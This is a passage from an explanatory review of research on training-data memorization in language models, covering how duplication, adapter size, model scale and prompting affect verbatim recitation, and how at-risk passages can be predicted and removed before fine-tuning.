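| Conversations | 4,500 | 106 | 5,600 | 84 |
| Emails | 3,200 | 5,100 | 10,000 | 17,800 |

An ending of 50 tokens contains 43 overlapping runs of eight tokens. In a typical recited conversation from the slowly learned group, each run therefore occurred about 130 times elsewhere in the data, compared with about twice in a similar conversation that Pythia did not recite.

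Emails are the exception, since Pythia's unrecited emails had more overlap than the recited ones. Borkar and colleagues suggest this is because so many Enron emails share headers, disclaimers and forwarded text that eight-token runs are common in both groups. When they counted runs of 32 tokens instead, the recited emails had more overlap in every group. The figures for web pages and books are weak evidence because each group contains only 2 to 27 recited passages.

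Pythia's pre-training data is public, so Borkar and colleagues could also count how often the same runs occur there. Passages with a very low starting loss overlapped with it by far the most. For code, the median total count was 97,500 for these passages and 114 for the slowly learned ones. How easily a model learned a passage was associated with overlap with the pre-training data, and whether it could recite the passage with repetition within the fine-tuning data.

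This explains at most some stock phrases. The medical phrase that a summarizer amplified up to 500-fold occurred in at most seven training summaries, so heavy repetition in the data cannot explain the amplification. The recitation test also does not show whether the models use the repeated runs when they continue other texts.

### Repeating one example in a medical model

The comparison of matched passages is a correlation, because Borkar and colleagues did not change how often any wording occurred. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, varied this frequency on a very small scale. Savine fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 3,000 texts from medical literature about drug side effects, averaging 36 tokens each. Copies of one text, about two patients who became ill after taking a nausea drug with antidepressants, replaced 16 or 32 of the others.

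Savine then gave the model the first half of the text and measured the longest run of tokens that its continuation shared with the second half, which was 26 tokens long.

| Copies in the training data | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

With 16 copies, the model recited the text only at the lowest temperature, which is close to greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, it finished the sentence in different words but still named the drug. With 32 copies, about 1% of the training set, it recited the text at every temperature. Sampling at higher temperatures can therefore prevent the model from reciting wording it has partly learned, but may not do so once the wording is common enough in the training set. The table shows a single output per setting for one text, so the number of copies needed may be quite different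 for other texts.

The longest shared run is also a rough measure. In one of Savine's examples, the model scored 85% when it ended a sentence with "intake" where the original had "use". Another continuation gave all the same medical information in a different word order and scored 54%.

Savine also varied the size of the adapter. Many developers fine-tune a large model by training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. The adapter's size depends on its "rank". In the thesis, Savine measured the effect of rank with a membership test rather than recitation. The test compares how probable a text is under the fine-tuned model and under the base model, and uses the ratio to predict whether the text was in the training data.

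The score for this test is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text ranks above a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With adapters on the "value" matrices, which determine what information one token passes to another, the AUC rose from 0.80 at rank 1 to 0.83 at rank 4. With adapters on all the attention matrices, it stopped rising at a rank of about 50. A rank-4 adapter on the "query" matrices, which help determine which tokens the model attends to, reached only 0.72, so where the adapter was placed mattered more than its size in these tests. A higher AUC shows that training left a clearer trace in the model, but the model may not be able to recite more text.

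### Predicting and removing the passages at risk

Borkar and colleagues found that they could predict which passages a model would recite before fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned a base model once, recorded which passages it recited, and trained a classifier on those results. The classifier uses six measurements that need only the base model and the text:

- how far the passage shrinks when compressed
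- the base model's perplexity on the passage
- how unevenly its errors are spread over the tokens
- how strongly the passage would change the model's parameters (the size of the gradient)
- the fall in loss after one training step
- the same fall as a proportion of the starting loss

With duplicates removed, the AUC for Pythia ranged from 0.900 for conversations to 0.999 for books. The lowest AUC across the three models was 0.850, for Llama on emails. Compressibility alone was weak, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.78 for Pythia. With duplicates restored, compressibility and the number of copies together reached an AUC of about 0.95 for conversations in all three models. Duplicated and templated text evidently explains most of the recitation in conversations.

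A classifier with a high AUC can still miss most of the recited passages if only its top-ranked passages are checked. On a second set of a million passages, the 1% that the classifier ranked highest for Pythia contained 94.6% of the recited web pages but only 7.2% of the recited conversations. The figure for conversations is low partly because Pythia recited about 40,000 of them, so even a perfect list of 10,000 would have contained only a quarter. Over 99% of the entries on the web page list were false alarms.

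Ranking the passages by the base model's perplexity alone did almost as well as the classifier on some kinds of text, with 89.1% for web pages and 7.3% for conversations. The classifier's clearest advantage was on mathematics, where it found 73.5% and the perplexity ranking found 39.1%. Savine, by contrast, found no link between the base model's perplexity and recitation, possibly because the medical texts were so similar.

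Borkar and colleagues then removed the tenth of the data that the classifier ranked highest and fine-tuned Qwen again. As a control, they also removed a random tenth.

| Source | All data | Random 10% removed | Highest-ranked 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
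| Conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

Perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Much of the reduction comes directly from removing the passages, because a model can hardly recite a passage it did not see. In the earlier ranking test, the top tenth contained 37% of the conversations that Qwen recited, and removing that tenth lowered the rate by 40%. This shows that developers can find risky passages and leave them out. It is weaker evidence on whether the remaining passages become harder to recite once some of the text that shares their wording is gone. Choubey and colleagues' limit on four-word runs targets that shared wording more directly, but they did not test recitation.

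### Larger models recite more

To measure the effect of model size, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. The recitation rate m grew with the number of parameters N as a power law:

$$m \propto N^b$$

| Source | Exponent b | 95% interval | Effect of ten times as many parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.39 | 0.15–0.63 | 2.5 times the rate |
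| Code | 0.43 | 0.15–0.72 | 2.7 times the rate |
| Web pages | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | 6.8 times the rate |

The largest model has 14 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the smallest, which has 0.5 billion. By these exponents, it should recite about four times as much code and conversation and 16 times as much web text. It also recited 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest model could recite, so a larger model mostly adds to what a smaller one memorizes.

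The intervals for conversations and code are wide because each line is fitted to only five points. For conversations, the increase from the smallest to the largest model could be less than twofold or as much as eightfold. Models with 14 billion parameters are also small by 2026 standards, and these results don't show how far the trend continues.

Training a small model to imitate a larger one does not avoid memorization either. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code and then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version to match its predictions on the same data. The smaller model recited 3.70% of the passages, compared with 3.72% after ordinary fine-tuning.

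### What models write without the opening

Barmina and colleagues compared models' ability to reproduce training text with their tendency to do so. They chose models whose training data is entirely public so that they could search it for every match. They used three base models without instruction tuning, Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma with further training on Danish and English text), and OLMo 3 (32 billion parameters).

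The models wrote up to 256 tokens, with sampling, from five kinds of prompt:

- no prompt, only the marker that starts a document
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by a volunteer for a public collection
- a sentence from a source that resembles the training data but is not part of it
- the first 50 tokens of a training document, as in the recitation test

The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, leaving out loops. Each share is based on 10,000 outputs for one model, collection and kind of prompt.

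| Model and collection searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword (Danish) | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Sentence prompts led to far less copying than training openings did. Without any prompt, three of the four combinations of model and collection produced at least as much training text as they did from a training opening. The exception was DFM Decoder on Common Pile, which produced less because the model mostly writes Danish without a prompt and Common Pile is an English collection.

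Barmina and colleagues combine the two settings in one propensity score:

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

Here f_p is the amount of reproduction with an ordinary prompt, and f_c is the amount when the prompt is the opening of a training text. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82, and for everyday sentences it is 0.08. Because the score is relative, two models with the same score can copy very different amounts. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting f_p and f_c with it.

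OLMo 3's 41.4% comes mostly from outputs resembling computer code, which made up 82% of what it generated without a prompt. Among the remaining outputs, 8.7% contained a long match, compared with 6.3% when it was prompted with training openings. Without a prompt, Comma's long matches were often software licences and code, and DFM Decoder's Danish ones were formulaic notices from old newspapers. Duplication was not the only cause, since Comma still produced more long matches without a prompt (6.6%) than from training openings (5.1%) when counting only those whose first 50 tokens occur once in the training data.

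Given the opening of a training document, the models wrote the true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches in the last column came from other training documents, so a standard recitation test, which checks only for the expected ending, would not count them.

None of this establishes how much a fine-tuned summarizer would recite. Its prompt is a document to summarize, which is unlike any of the five, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to models with further training. Their 50-token threshold would also miss the stock phrases in the medical summaries. An earlier study, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), used a threshold closer to the length of those phrases. It tested chat models with ordinary requests and counted matches of at least 50 characters against a large copy of the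 web. One of the stock phrases, "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", has 49 characters. According to Barmina and colleagues, up to 15% of a chat model's output in that study consisted of such matches. The 2024 study also measured human-written stories and film reviews in the same way, a baseline that most recitation tests lack.

Later training does not quickly erase what a model memorized earlier. DFM Decoder was trained on 30 billion more tokens, a third of them from Common Pile, and when given the openings of training documents it still reproduced long Common Pile passages almost as often as Comma did. Fine-tuning can even make memorized text easier to extract. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced long passages of books that they had most likely learned in pre-training.
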